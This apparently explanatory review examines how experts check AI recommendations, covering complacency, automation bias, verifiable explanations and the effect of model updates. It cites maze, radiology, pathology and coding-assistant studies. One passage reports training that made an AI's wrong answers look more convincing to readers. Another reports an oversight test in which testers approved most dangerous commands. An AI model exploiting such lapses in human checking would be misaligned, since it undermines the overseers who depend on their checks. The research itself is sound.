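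The figure of zero in study 3 comes from only 15 people, who saw an unusually helpful explanation. The path changed colour after it crossed a wall, which amounts to a warning that the answer is wrong. A real system could give this warning only if another program had found the mistake, as when a programmer's code fails an automatic test. With an ordinary drawn path, participants still accepted some wrong exits in hard mazes, although they could have caught every one by tracing the path.

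The explanations and the size of the maze changed how much effort a check took, and the bonus changed the loss a check could avoid. None of the studies varied the other part of the rule for when to check, the believed error rate, which an update can make badly wrong. The AI's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout, and participants had seen it fail on about one in five practice mazes. The researchers also spread its errors over mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that nobody would notice a pattern. Participants therefore had good reason to stay suspicious, and they had not learned to accept the AI's answers for any group of mazes without checking.

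The researchers also counted how often participants accepted mistakes, not how often they checked. A participant who accepted a wrong exit might have ignored the written directions, or might have read them and lost her place. Ignoring them would lower the checking rate, while losing her place would lower the catch rate. The bonus study separates the two rates better than the other studies do, because it changed the reward and kept the check the same. But participants who wanted the 50 cents might have traced the path more carefully as well as more often.

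In the maze studies, participants could check the AI's recommendations quickly, but the model was never updated. Whether the participants count as experts depends on the definition. They had all the knowledge that the check required, since an ordinary adult can trace a path through a maze. But they didn't have a professional's workload or years of experience with one system, and they risked losing no more than a small payment.

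### Explanations that let the user verify the answer

The maze results fit Fok and Weld's broader argument that explanations of AI recommendations improve decisions only to the extent that they let the user verify the answer. They compared 29 results from published experiments by whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 24 cases, the explanation didn't allow verification. The pair clearly failed to do better in 21 of these, and in the other three, showing the AI's answer and stated confidence without the explanation helped just as much. In all five cases where the explanation allowed verification, including the mazes, the pair did better.

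Two of their examples show the difference. Asked where Einstein was born, an AI answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says so. A reader needs only that sentence to confirm the answer. Another AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights a passage in which the reviewer praises the special effects. The passage is real and the reason is plausible, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. To discover this, the reader has to read the whole review, which the AI was supposed to spare her.

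A small change to a question can make the answer slow to check. If a maze has three exits and the AI names the nearest, a path drawn to that exit proves only that the exit can be reached. To confirm that it is the nearest, the user would also need the shortest paths to the other two. An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. The user may then reject a good recommendation, or may have to solve the problem from the beginning to confirm it.

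The match across the 29 results is striking but not conclusive. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the experiments had been published. The tasks also differ between the two groups. Many of the failures come from predictions of income, reoffending or house prices, where the case file doesn't settle the answer and no explanation could, while the successes come from mazes and questions with definite answers. The comparison therefore can't fully separate the effect of the explanation from that of the task.

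*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) objects that explanations can be useful for more than verification. It argues that verifiability amounts to usefulness only when the explanation directly reveals the truth, and that Fok and Weld ignore how explanations, predictions and the features of a case vary together. Suppose an AI tends to give vague reasons when it is wrong and precise ones when it is right. A user who has noticed this can use it to decide which answers to examine, even though a vague reason doesn't prove that an answer is wrong.

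The objection is correct for a model that doesn't change, but an update can make one kind of evidence unreliable while the other stays valid. A path through a wall is invalid whichever model drew it, whereas a link between vague reasons and wrong answers is something the user has to learn about one model, and the next version may give precise reasons for its mistakes. A user who relies on such a cue is still relying on the old error pattern, even though it feels like checking the individual case. The argument that the error pattern doesn't matter therefore applies only to checks that test the answer against something outside the model.

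Some evidence suggests that training can remove such cues. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well readers could tell right answers from wrong ones when shown the AI's explanation. In a trial using selected competition maths problems, 19 students judged 84% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 81% when they also saw the explanation. The researchers then used AI models as readers, because the models' judgements had agreed moderately well with the students'.

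Zhu and colleagues compared successive stages in the training of the same model, which resemble updates. After the stage that trains a model to give the kind of answer people prefer, the mistakes of a small model, Tulu 3.1, on school maths problems became harder to spot. Among the wrong answers that readers had accepted on sight, the share they rejected after reading the explanation fell from 72% to 60%. The researchers suggest that more fluent explanations made the mistakes look more convincing. Some of the change may have occurred because a model that improves tends to be left with mistakes on harder problems. Either way, a reader whose only check was to read the explanation would have caught a smaller share of the errors after the change.

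### Catching an error and correcting it

Even a perfect check can show that a recommendation is wrong without supplying the right answer. Fok and Weld describe two people, Avery and Blake, who have to assign each image to one of 1,000 categories with the help of an AI that is right 10% of the time. The AI's explanations let both of them tell perfectly when it is right. When it is wrong, they classify the image themselves, and Avery gets 80% of images right unaided while Blake gets 50%. Avery therefore finishes with 82% right and Blake with 55%, although neither ever accepts a wrong recommendation.

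It therefore matters which cases the AI gets wrong, even for an expert who checks everything. Suppose the old version is wrong on 20 cases in 100, all of a kind that the expert gets right nine times out of ten. She catches all 20 errors, decides those cases herself, and gets about 2 wrong. The updated version is wrong on only 15 cases, but they are of a kind that she gets right only half the time. She now gets 7 or 8 wrong, even though the AI makes fewer errors and she still catches them all.

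Checking is also worth less when errors are hard to correct. In Huang and colleagues' worked example, the AI is wrong 35% of the time, and a success is worth 14 points more to the worker than a failure. If correcting an error took no effort and always worked, a perfect check would be worth 4.9 points per task. But a worker who redoes a task succeeds only 75% of the time, and the slowest worker uses 5 points of effort to redo it. For that worker, the same check is worth about 1.9 points, so a check that takes 2 points of effort is no longer worthwhile.

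This problem doesn't arise in many binary decisions, because someone who knows that "match" is wrong also knows that "no match" is right. It is more serious for open-ended work such as code or treatment plans, where ruling out one answer leaves many others. A professional's ability to correct mistakes comes from her own training and can be measured without the AI. Researchers can also time her checks. But the view also assumes that experts keep checking recommendations they have learned to trust, and that their usual check exposes mistakes the old model never made. These two assumptions need evidence from real use.

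## The view that better models make experts check less

Researchers who study automation in cockpits and control rooms have long worried that people stop watching a machine that rarely fails. By the same argument, an update that makes an AI adviser more accurate can do harm, because the expert meets fewer mistakes, checks less often, and misses a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

Unlike the argument about learned error patterns, this argument applies even when an update adds no new errors. Suppose one in ten of an AI's code suggestions is faulty, always in the way it handles dates, and a programmer runs a date test on every suggestion. An update removes most of these faults and adds no others, so it is fully compatible. Suggestions now almost never fail the test, and after two months she stops running it, even though she knows the remaining faults well and could catch them in seconds.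 A developer who tested the update only for new errors would not have found this problem.

### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers use "complacency" more narrowly than in everyday speech, where it suggests smugness or neglect. Most definitions share three conditions, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019): a person monitors an automated system, she does so less often than some standard requires, and failures result. The programmer who stopped testing meets the first condition. Whether she meets the second depends on how often she ought to test, which is hard to settle, and she meets the third only once she misses a faulty suggestion.

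Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. A doctor who never opens a scan because the software marked it clear may be complacent, whereas one who opens it, sees a shadow and still defers to the software shows automation bias. Complacency lowers the checking rate, while automation bias can also lower the catch rate, because users who check may discount what they see.

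Complacency and automation bias are hard to separate in practice. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats them as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central part. A doctor can have a scan open without taking it in, and an observer could reasonably call this either a missed check or a failed one.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, and an omission error is failing to act because the system gave no warning. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced alarms that failed to sound, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms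 became less complacent about alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they were no less complacent about the diagnoses and made no fewer commission errors.

The experiment had only 24 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit for diagnoses. But if the result holds, an AI's failure makes people check for that kind of failure without making them more careful in general. Experts whose caution comes from the old model's mistakes may then have little protection against different kinds of mistakes.

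### The early automation experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In four half-hour flight simulation sessions, 40 people steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. They had to step in when the system missed a malfunction. For some participants, the system's detection rate stayed constant, either low or high. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

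After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people whose automation kept changing in reliability. The more direct conclusion is that people stop watching a system whose behaviour never changes. The result is often taken as proof that reliable machines make people careless, but the constant group included people with a poor system. Merritt and colleagues cite another experiment that varied the level of reliability. People in it detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

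In the 1993 study, people became less vigilant only when they had other work to do. When their only task was to watch for malfunctions, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Merritt and colleagues conclude that complacency is mainly a shift of attention from the automated task to tasks people must do themselves. They also report two failed attempts to prevent this shift by putting the automated task in the middle of the screen.

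This helps predict which experts an update will affect. A radiologist with one scan and plenty of time resembles the participants who only had to watch for malfunctions. A doctor reading a recommendation on a busy ward has much more reason to turn her attention to other tasks. Most professionals who use an AI adviser do so partly to save time for other work, so their situation is probably closer to the one in which vigilance fell.

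*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model, based on neural networks, that reproduces the basic loss of vigilance, the effect of changing reliability, and the effect of occasionally returning control to the person. If a simple network can reproduce these results, complacency may come from ordinary learning and need not involve laziness. A person who checks a hundred times and finds no errors has correctly learned that the system is rarely wrong.

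Experience with failures makes people check more. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a diagnostic aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. They report that failures had stronger effects than the time worked before them. A better model fails less often, so people have less of the experience that most encourages them to check.

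Parasuraman and Manzey's review concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't cure it. It also concludes that automation bias affects both groups and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. If complacency is learned, more practice with a reliable system wouldn't cure it, because that practice mostly confirms that checks find nothing. Bahner and colleagues' result suggests that practice that includes failures is an exception, although it helped only with failures of the same kind.

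### What happens when automation does more

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found a similar trade-off when automation took over more of the work. Some systems only gathered or analysed information, while others also chose an action or carried it out. The more a system did, the better people and machine performed together while it was working (average rank correlation 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1). When the system broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had received more help did worse (average correlation −0.34).

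The losses were greatest when a system went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. An update can make the same change, for example if a program that used to highlight abnormal blood results starts to recommend a drug. An update that only makes the drug recommendations more accurate doesn't change how much the program does, so the meta-analysis is less relevant to it.

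A breakdown also differs from a wrong recommendation. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects knows that something has happened and has to fly the aircraft, perhaps with rusty skills and a poor grasp of the situation, while a doctor who receives a wrong recommendation gets no such signal. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence of how well people take over than of how often they check.

Nearly all the participants were students. Experts took part in only three of the 18 experiments. The trade-off didn't clearly differ for them, but three experiments are too few to rule out a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning call the criteria for selecting the 18 experiments reasonable, but doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces.

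### Advice that is right 65% or 90% of the time

A more recent experiment is closer to an expert's work with an AI adviser, because participants judged one recommendation at a time and could see some of the reasoning behind it. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) asked 193 people, mostly young students, to choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions. The better vehicle depended on three factors: travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover it. The weight of each factor varied between missions, and hazards such as thunderstorms could change any of the three.

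A program called the Recommender named the better vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. It sometimes left a hazard out of its calculation or got the size of a hazard's effect wrong. Participants had 60 seconds to choose a plan and say whether the program's information was accurate, and then learned whether they had been right.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The Recommender's information was accurate in 65% of missions for two groups, whose instructions called the program "only reasonably reliable", and in 90% for the other two, whose instructions called it "highly reliable" but imperfect. At each accuracy level, one group saw only the program's final scores for both vehicles. The other also saw which hazards the program had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each, so participants could check these figures against the map and spot omissions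 or errors.

| Result | 65% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted, with the accuracy of the information also judged correctly | 88% | 93% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 17.2 seconds | 14.3 seconds |
| Trust, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 2.30 | 3.14 |
| Wrong plans rejected, detailed display only | 76% | 65% |

When the plan was right, people using the weaker program did worse than people using the stronger one with the simpler display, but not when the display was detailed. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency kept people from rejecting good advice just because the program was often wrong. This is probably part of the explanation, but their measure also counts people as failing if they accepted the right plan but misjudged the information behind it, so some of the difference may reflect mistakes that didn't affect which plan they chose.

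Users of the stronger program rejected about as many of its wrong plans with the detailed display (65%) as with the simpler one (67%), although the researchers had hoped that the extra information would also help them reject bad advice. With the detailed display, participants accepted 35% of the stronger program's wrong plans, compared with 24% of the weaker program's. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that users of the stronger program didn't examine the extra information closely.

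The evidence for this is weak. Across all four groups, neither reliability nor the display had a clear effect on how many wrong plans people rejected, and the two didn't clearly interact. The difference between 76% and 65% comes from a comparison the researchers had planned. Their p-value of 0.02 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.04. The stronger program gave inaccurate information in only 12 of the 120 missions, and its plan was still right in some of those, so each participant had few chances to reject a wrong plan from it. This makes the 65% imprecise.

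The effects are unlikely to be explained by the stronger program's rare mistakes being harder to spot. When the researchers repeated their analysis on the 90 missions that were identical for both programs, the effects were as strong or stronger.

Even if the effect is real, people weren't necessarily worse off with the stronger program. At these rejection rates, users would act on equally many wrong plans from both programs if the stronger one recommended about 69 wrong plans for every 100 from the weaker one. In the experiment, the stronger program gave inaccurate information in 12 missions, compared with 42 for the weaker one. If inaccurate information led to a wrong plan equally often in both programs, users of the stronger program acted on fewer than half as many wrong plans.

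The participants were novices, and Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that novices differ from experts in motivation and skill. It is also uncertain whether the detailed display let participants check recommendations quickly, because the experiment didn't compare people who had the Recommender with people who chose a vehicle without it.

### When checking less is the right response

Some researchers object to calling such behaviour complacent. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about accident investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's argument from 2000 that to "claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", when the fault may lie in the system's design. A person with several tasks can't watch all of them at once, and checking an automated task that almost never fails leaves her less time for tasks that may need more attention. On this view, she is complacent only if she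 checks less often than the best possible strategy would require. Missing an error doesn't prove she was complacent, since even someone who follows the best strategy will miss some.

A check is worth making only if the expected loss it prevents outweighs the time and effort it takes, so a large enough fall in the error rate can make checking wasteful. Suppose, for illustration, that a check takes 2 minutes and exposes 90% of errors, and that an unnoticed error wastes 60 more minutes than one the expert catches. Checking every recommendation then saves time only if more than about 3.7% of them are wrong. The table shows the results for 1,000 recommendations.

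| Wrong recommendations | What the expert does | Errors that get through | Minutes lost to checks and unnoticed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (old model) | Checks everything | 10 | 2,600 |
| 5% (modest update) | Checks everything | 5 | 2,300 |
| 5% (modest update) | Stops checking | 50 | 3,000 |
| 2% (large update) | Checks everything | 2 | 2,120 |
| 2% (large update) | Stops checking | 20 | 1,200 |

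After the large update, an expert who stops checking misses twice as many errors as she did with the old model, but she is right to stop because she loses less than half as much time. After the modest update, stopping leaves her worse off than she was with the old model. In both cases, an outsider would see an expert who has stopped checking and is missing more errors than before. To tell which expert is complacent, the outsider would need to know the error rate and how much time checking and missed errors take.

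The best checking rate also depends on whose losses count. If an unnoticed error wastes an hour of the expert's time but does her patient far more harm, she may check often enough for her own interests but too little for the patient's. This is more likely if her employer rewards only speed. Moray and Inagaki's point about blame applies here, because the cause is her incentives or workload, and the remedy would be to change those rather than warn her to be more careful.

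Accident records can't settle the question because they contain only the cases that went wrong. Aerossurance reports that British rail investigators found complacency or over-familiarity in 75% of accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005. In a 2015 near miss near Doncaster, a team had walked back from its work site safely while trains were running, so it did the same after lunch. The investigators' files don't include all the similar walks that ended safely, so the 75% figure can't show how dangerous the habit was. The team still made a poor decision, because one safe walk is very weak evidence when someone could be killed.

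People may also start out checking more than they need to. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, review earlier evidence that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect system is. In one experiment, the researchers told three groups that a system was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, when it was 75% reliable for everyone. The groups that heard 60% and 75% underestimated its reliability, while the group that heard 90% was more accurate. An expert who underestimates her AI's reliability will check too often. If good experience with a new version corrects her estimate, she will check less, closer to the best rate.

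Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to calculate the best monitoring rate for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. They assigned penalties to the ways people could divide their attention and applied the model to earlier experimental data. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others did, but they became more efficient over time. Complacency should have made their monitoring worse as their good experience accumulated, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that the overall poor monitoring didn't fit complacency as an explanation.

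In their model, the best way to divide attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was, but in the example above, a lower error rate can make checking a waste of time. How often a person should check therefore depends on how a researcher describes the task and the losses from checking too much or too little, so reasonable researchers could disagree about whether a person is complacent.

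Both sides of this dispute can accept that people check reliable systems less, but they disagree about whether people then check too little. The answer may not matter much to a patient or customer affected by an undetected error, but it matters to an employer, who should leave experts alone if they reduce their checking by about the right amount.

### What a study has to measure

To tell sensible monitoring from complacency, researchers have to record how often people examine the evidence behind a recommendation and compare this with the best rate for the task. Many studies record only the errors people miss, but a missed error may mean that someone didn't check, checked and overlooked the problem, or saw it and deferred to the machine. Merritt and colleagues point out that inferring complacency from missed errors and then using it to explain them is also somewhat circular.

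Ideally, researchers would also ask each person what they think the error rate is. An expert who skips checks because she underestimates the error rate needs better information, while one who knows the rate but whose attention drifts needs a different working arrangement.

| Study | Comparison | Evidence about checking | Best rate calculated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Constant or alternating reliability | Failures detected | No |
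| Gegoff and colleagues | Separate groups, with 65% or 90% reliable advice | Decisions and how long they took | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same people with a strong aid, a weak aid and no aid | Decisions and how long they took | No |
| Bagheri and Jamieson | Earlier data from a flight simulation | How people monitored the automation | Yes |

Response times are a poor substitute for a record of what people looked at. Gegoff and colleagues' participants decided about three seconds faster with the stronger program, which could mean that they skipped checks or spent less time puzzling over bad information. The researchers say their data can't show how much people checked. They suggest that future studies track eye movements or hide each piece of information until the participant asks to see it.

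Merritt and colleagues cite eye-tracking experiments in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. These results support the claim that less checking leads to missed failures, but not the claim that those people checked less than they should have.

Merritt and colleagues studied why some people are more prone to complacency than others. They asked 475 online workers about their attitudes and how often they would monitor automation in imagined situations with a heavy workload. People with a more favourable attitude towards monitoring gave less complacent answers (a correlation of −0.42), and this attitude predicted complacency better than the other traits measured, including a general tendency to trust machines. Two experts who trust an updated model equally might therefore check it at quite different rates. Since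 the participants only imagined the situations, the result may partly reflect a wish to give consistent answers.

Zhang and colleagues may have excluded the most complacent participants from their own experiment. They asked 36 students to sort shapes into two categories alone, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, and with one that was right 50% of the time. Response times for correct answers didn't clearly differ between the two aids. But before the analysis, the researchers removed four people who got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the better aid was wrong, reasoning that they weren't actively engaged in the task. People who had stopped looking at the shapes and just followed a usually reliable aid would have produced the same results.

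The comparisons also differ from an update. Gegoff and colleagues gave each group one version of the program throughout, so nobody moved from the weaker version to the stronger one. Zhang and colleagues' students used both aids, but in separate sessions, in varying order, and with a different cartoon figure for each, which made the change of adviser obvious. Parasuraman and colleagues changed the reliability for some participants every ten minutes, far more often than any developer replaces a model.

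A comparison between groups shows where people's habits settle with a better or worse adviser, but not how quickly an experienced user of the worse one changes her habits after an update. For a while, she may check the new version as often as she checked the old one. If so, she would get the full benefit of the improvement at first, then lose part of it as good experience leads her to check less.

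Errors in cases that an expert has learned to trust would therefore do the most damage just after an update, and less as she relearns which cases to trust. Complacency should do little damage at first and more later. An employer who watches for problems only in the first month after an update could catch the new errors but miss the slow decline in checking.

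## Do experts check when checking is quick?

A quick check protects an expert from new errors only if she makes it and acts on what she finds. Professionals let wrong recommendations through in three ways. Some never look at the evidence. Others look, but the AI's answer has already influenced what they notice or how they judge it. And some recognise the error but don't correct it, for example because they fear blame for overruling the software.

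An expert can fail to check a recommendation, check it but miss the error, or notice the error and let it stand. Checking and catch rates can both be high despite the third failure. The three also need different remedies, since reminding a doctor to look at a scan doesn't help if she has already looked. Except for some figures on programmers, which span several model releases, the studies below used the same AI throughout, so they show how professionals check but not how an update changes their checking.

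### Airport screeners

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 30 certified airport screeners and 31 students could find guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Participants had up to 20 seconds for each of 265 images. Half of each group worked alone, and the other half could use an automated aid, which put a red frame around a suspicious bag or object and otherwise displayed "No target". The screeners were experts at the task but had tried the aid on only 32 practice images.

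The aid never missed a weapon, but it sometimes gave a false alarm or drew its frame around the wrong object. Participants knew only that the aid might fail. The detection score in the table measures how well people distinguish bags with a weapon from bags without one, and a score of zero is equivalent to guessing.

| | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Detection score, working alone | 2.29 | 1.15 |
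| Detection score, with the aid | 2.33 | 1.49 |
| Agreed with the aid's alarms | 76% | 58% |
| Agreed with the aid's all-clears | 96% | 88% |
| Trust in the aid, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 3.95 |

The aid helped the students but made no clear difference to the screeners' detection score. The screeners still agreed with it more often than the students did, and the researchers had expected the opposite. Trust doesn't explain this, because the two groups' trust ratings didn't clearly differ.

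The screeners' skill probably explains why they agreed with the aid more often than the students did. The detection scores and response tendencies of people who worked alone imply that screeners found about 76% of the weapons and wrongly stopped about 6% of the harmless bags, while students found about 48% and wrongly stopped 11%. At those skill levels, screeners who ignored the aid completely would still have agreed with about 60% of its alarms and 94% of its all-clears, and students with about 40% and 89%. These gaps between the groups are roughly as large as the ones in the experiment. Experts agree more with a mostly accurate system because they are mostly right themselves, so a high agreement rate is poor evidence that they have stopped checking.

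The aid did influence the screeners somewhat, as they agreed with its alarms more often than their skill alone would predict. By the same calculation, they found about 84% of the weapons with the aid but wrongly stopped 9% of the harmless bags. They had become more willing to stop bags but no better at choosing which ones to stop. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experts used the aid to confirm their own decisions, while novices based their decisions on it. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask participants how they used the aid. The agreement rates exclude three of the 15 screeners who had the aid, because they chose to work without it.

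An alarm is also much quicker to check than an all-clear. If the aid frames an object, the screener only has to look at that object. To check an all-clear, she has to search the whole bag, as she would without the aid. This aid's all-clears were always right, so the experiment can't show whether screeners would have found a weapon the aid missed.

### Looking at a mammogram and missing the cancer

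Radiologists who work with AI face the same difference between alarms and all-clears. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 10 readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas and scored each one up to 100. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the 60 cases.

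The typical reader found 71% of those 14 cancers, or about 10, when working alone and 39%, or between five and six, with the AI. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the typical reading took 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing and 34 seconds when it marked four or more areas. Missing a cancer in the study had no consequences for anyone, whereas the harm to a real patient would far outweigh a few extra seconds of the reader's time.

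The readers kept examining the images when they had the AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, they fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without the AI. Such a small drop can hardly explain the loss of almost half of the detections, so it seems more likely that the AI steered the readers' checks than that they skipped checking. But a gaze rate doesn't show where people looked. A reader might have examined the image about as actively as before and spent less of that time on the part with the cancer.

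Another eye-tracking study makes this more plausible. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that Jessie Gommers and colleagues found radiologists with AI support were more accurate, and spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Directing radiologists' attention this way is useful as long as the AI flags the right places, but it leaves less attention for whatever the AI has missed.

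Part of the drop may also have a less worrying explanation. When the AI in the British study flagged a healthy breast, readers correctly cleared the woman 39% of the time, up from 21% without the AI. In one such case, six of the 10 readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did with the AI, even though it had marked three areas. The AI gave those areas low scores (35, 35 and 10), which may have reassured readers. Or readers may have become less willing to call women back for tests in the second round, which would have reduced both false alarms and detected cancers. The study can't rule this out because everyone read without the AI first.

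*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why radiology residents revised their grading of a mammogram after seeing an AI's answer. Their reasons were split fairly evenly between the AI pointing out something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and another or unclear reason. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. The final grade can be the same whether a doctor checks by looking again at an overlooked spot or defers to the AI because it disagrees with her.

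### Ten seconds to decide

Evidence from pathology is mixed on whether time pressure makes experts skip checks. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone, then the same 20 with an AI at least two weeks later. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown.

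Pathologists normally make this estimate at a glance, because counting the cells would take too long. Checking the AI's figure against the image therefore takes about as much effort as making an estimate without it. So the study tests experts on a fast task, rather than on one where checking the AI's answer is much less work than producing their own.

The AI reduced the average error in the experts' estimates from about 14 percentage points to 12. But some decisions depend on whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In 67 of the 560 assessments with the AI, the expert changed their estimate from one side of this threshold to the other, in agreement with the AI. The change corrected an error in 29 assessments and introduced one in 38 (about 7% of the 560).

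The 7% figure is hard to interpret. It is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so experts must have given up correct answers at a higher rate when the AI was wrong. But a pathologist who judges the same image twice may give different answers even without AI. The study had no group that repeated the task alone, so some of the 38 switches may have been ordinary variation.

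These harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown (19 each). The resulting estimates were off by 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, but this difference could easily be chance because there were so few cases and the errors varied so widely. The experts still seem to have used their own judgement when they had only 10 seconds, but they moved somewhat further towards the AI's figure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

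A laboratory countdown also differs from time pressure on a busy working day. A pathologist with 80 cases left can choose which to examine carefully and may skip some checks, but the participants had to spend 10 seconds on each image.

### When the expert sees the error and lets it stand

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) showed nine radiologists 20 brain scans, with and without an AI that marks possible aneurysms (dangerous bulges in an artery). On half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless spot. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up such a finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Another said the AI's findings also unsettle the doctors who order the scans, so radiologists have to justify disagreeing with it.

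In these cases, the patient has an unnecessary scan, or even an invasive examination, even though the check works. This is a different problem from believing the AI, and a better check wouldn't solve it. Doctors may find it easier to defend ordering an extra test than overruling a warning, especially if a lawyer later asks why they ignored the AI.

The three specialists in brain imaging, the most experienced readers in the experiment, showed little sign of following advice they didn't believe. They recommended 11 follow-up examinations for the harmless spots without the AI and nine with it. But they weren't treating real patients, so they had no reason to fear a lawsuit. Studies in which nothing is at stake probably underestimate how often professionals follow such advice.

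Experts can also be too reluctant to accept correct advice. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports on a Swedish screening trial of nearly 55,000 women, which raised concerns that radiologists agreed too often with the software's wrong flags and too rarely with its correct ones. Telling radiologists to trust the AI less might lead them to reject more of the wrong flags, but also more of the correct ones.

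### Programmers and the approve button

The clearest evidence of skipped checks comes from programming, where a check can take seconds. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can ask for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. The user reads a line or two, then approves or refuses the command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

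This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a programmer who reads every command will still approve nearly all of them if nearly all are harmless. It also doesn't help much to know that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, such as the choice of method.

A controlled test gives a better idea of how well people check. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

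The decline suggests fading attention, because a tester who can recognise a dangerous command at the start should still be able to do so an hour later. But it could also arise because people who approve everything without reading get through requests faster, and so may be overrepresented among those who reached 50. The testers also worked in a test environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs, and their skill as programmers is uncertain. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is far too low to assume that people check carefully when checking is quick.

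Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps individually than new users do. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions. A summary on the website jc-aiwiki puts the figure at over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the AI more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people who had used it about 10 times.

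Experienced users may therefore have switched from approving each step to watching the work and interrupting when something looks wrong. This could be a sensible use of their time, since most steps need no correction, but it requires them to be present and to recognise problems as they develop. The figures don't show how many errors the interruptions caught. People who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to delegate from the start.

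In the same study, the longest 0.1% of stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The longest stretches grew smoothly instead of jumping with each model release, which fits a gradual change of habit better than a sudden reaction to a new model. Users may also have been giving the AI longer tasks.

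Experts in a task also delegate more of it with each instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using an AI to rate each user's expertise in the task. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew which rules an accounting script had to follow. Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the AI and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Reading 3,200 words takes more than 10 minutes at an ordinary speed, so when experts delegate more, their checks also take longer, unless they can use a test or some other shortcut.

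Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in success with firm evidence, such as a passed test, compared with 4% of novices'. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These differences suggest that expertise helps people recover once an error is visible. They are weaker evidence that experts check more, because the AI judged expertise using what people asked it to verify and whether they corrected it.

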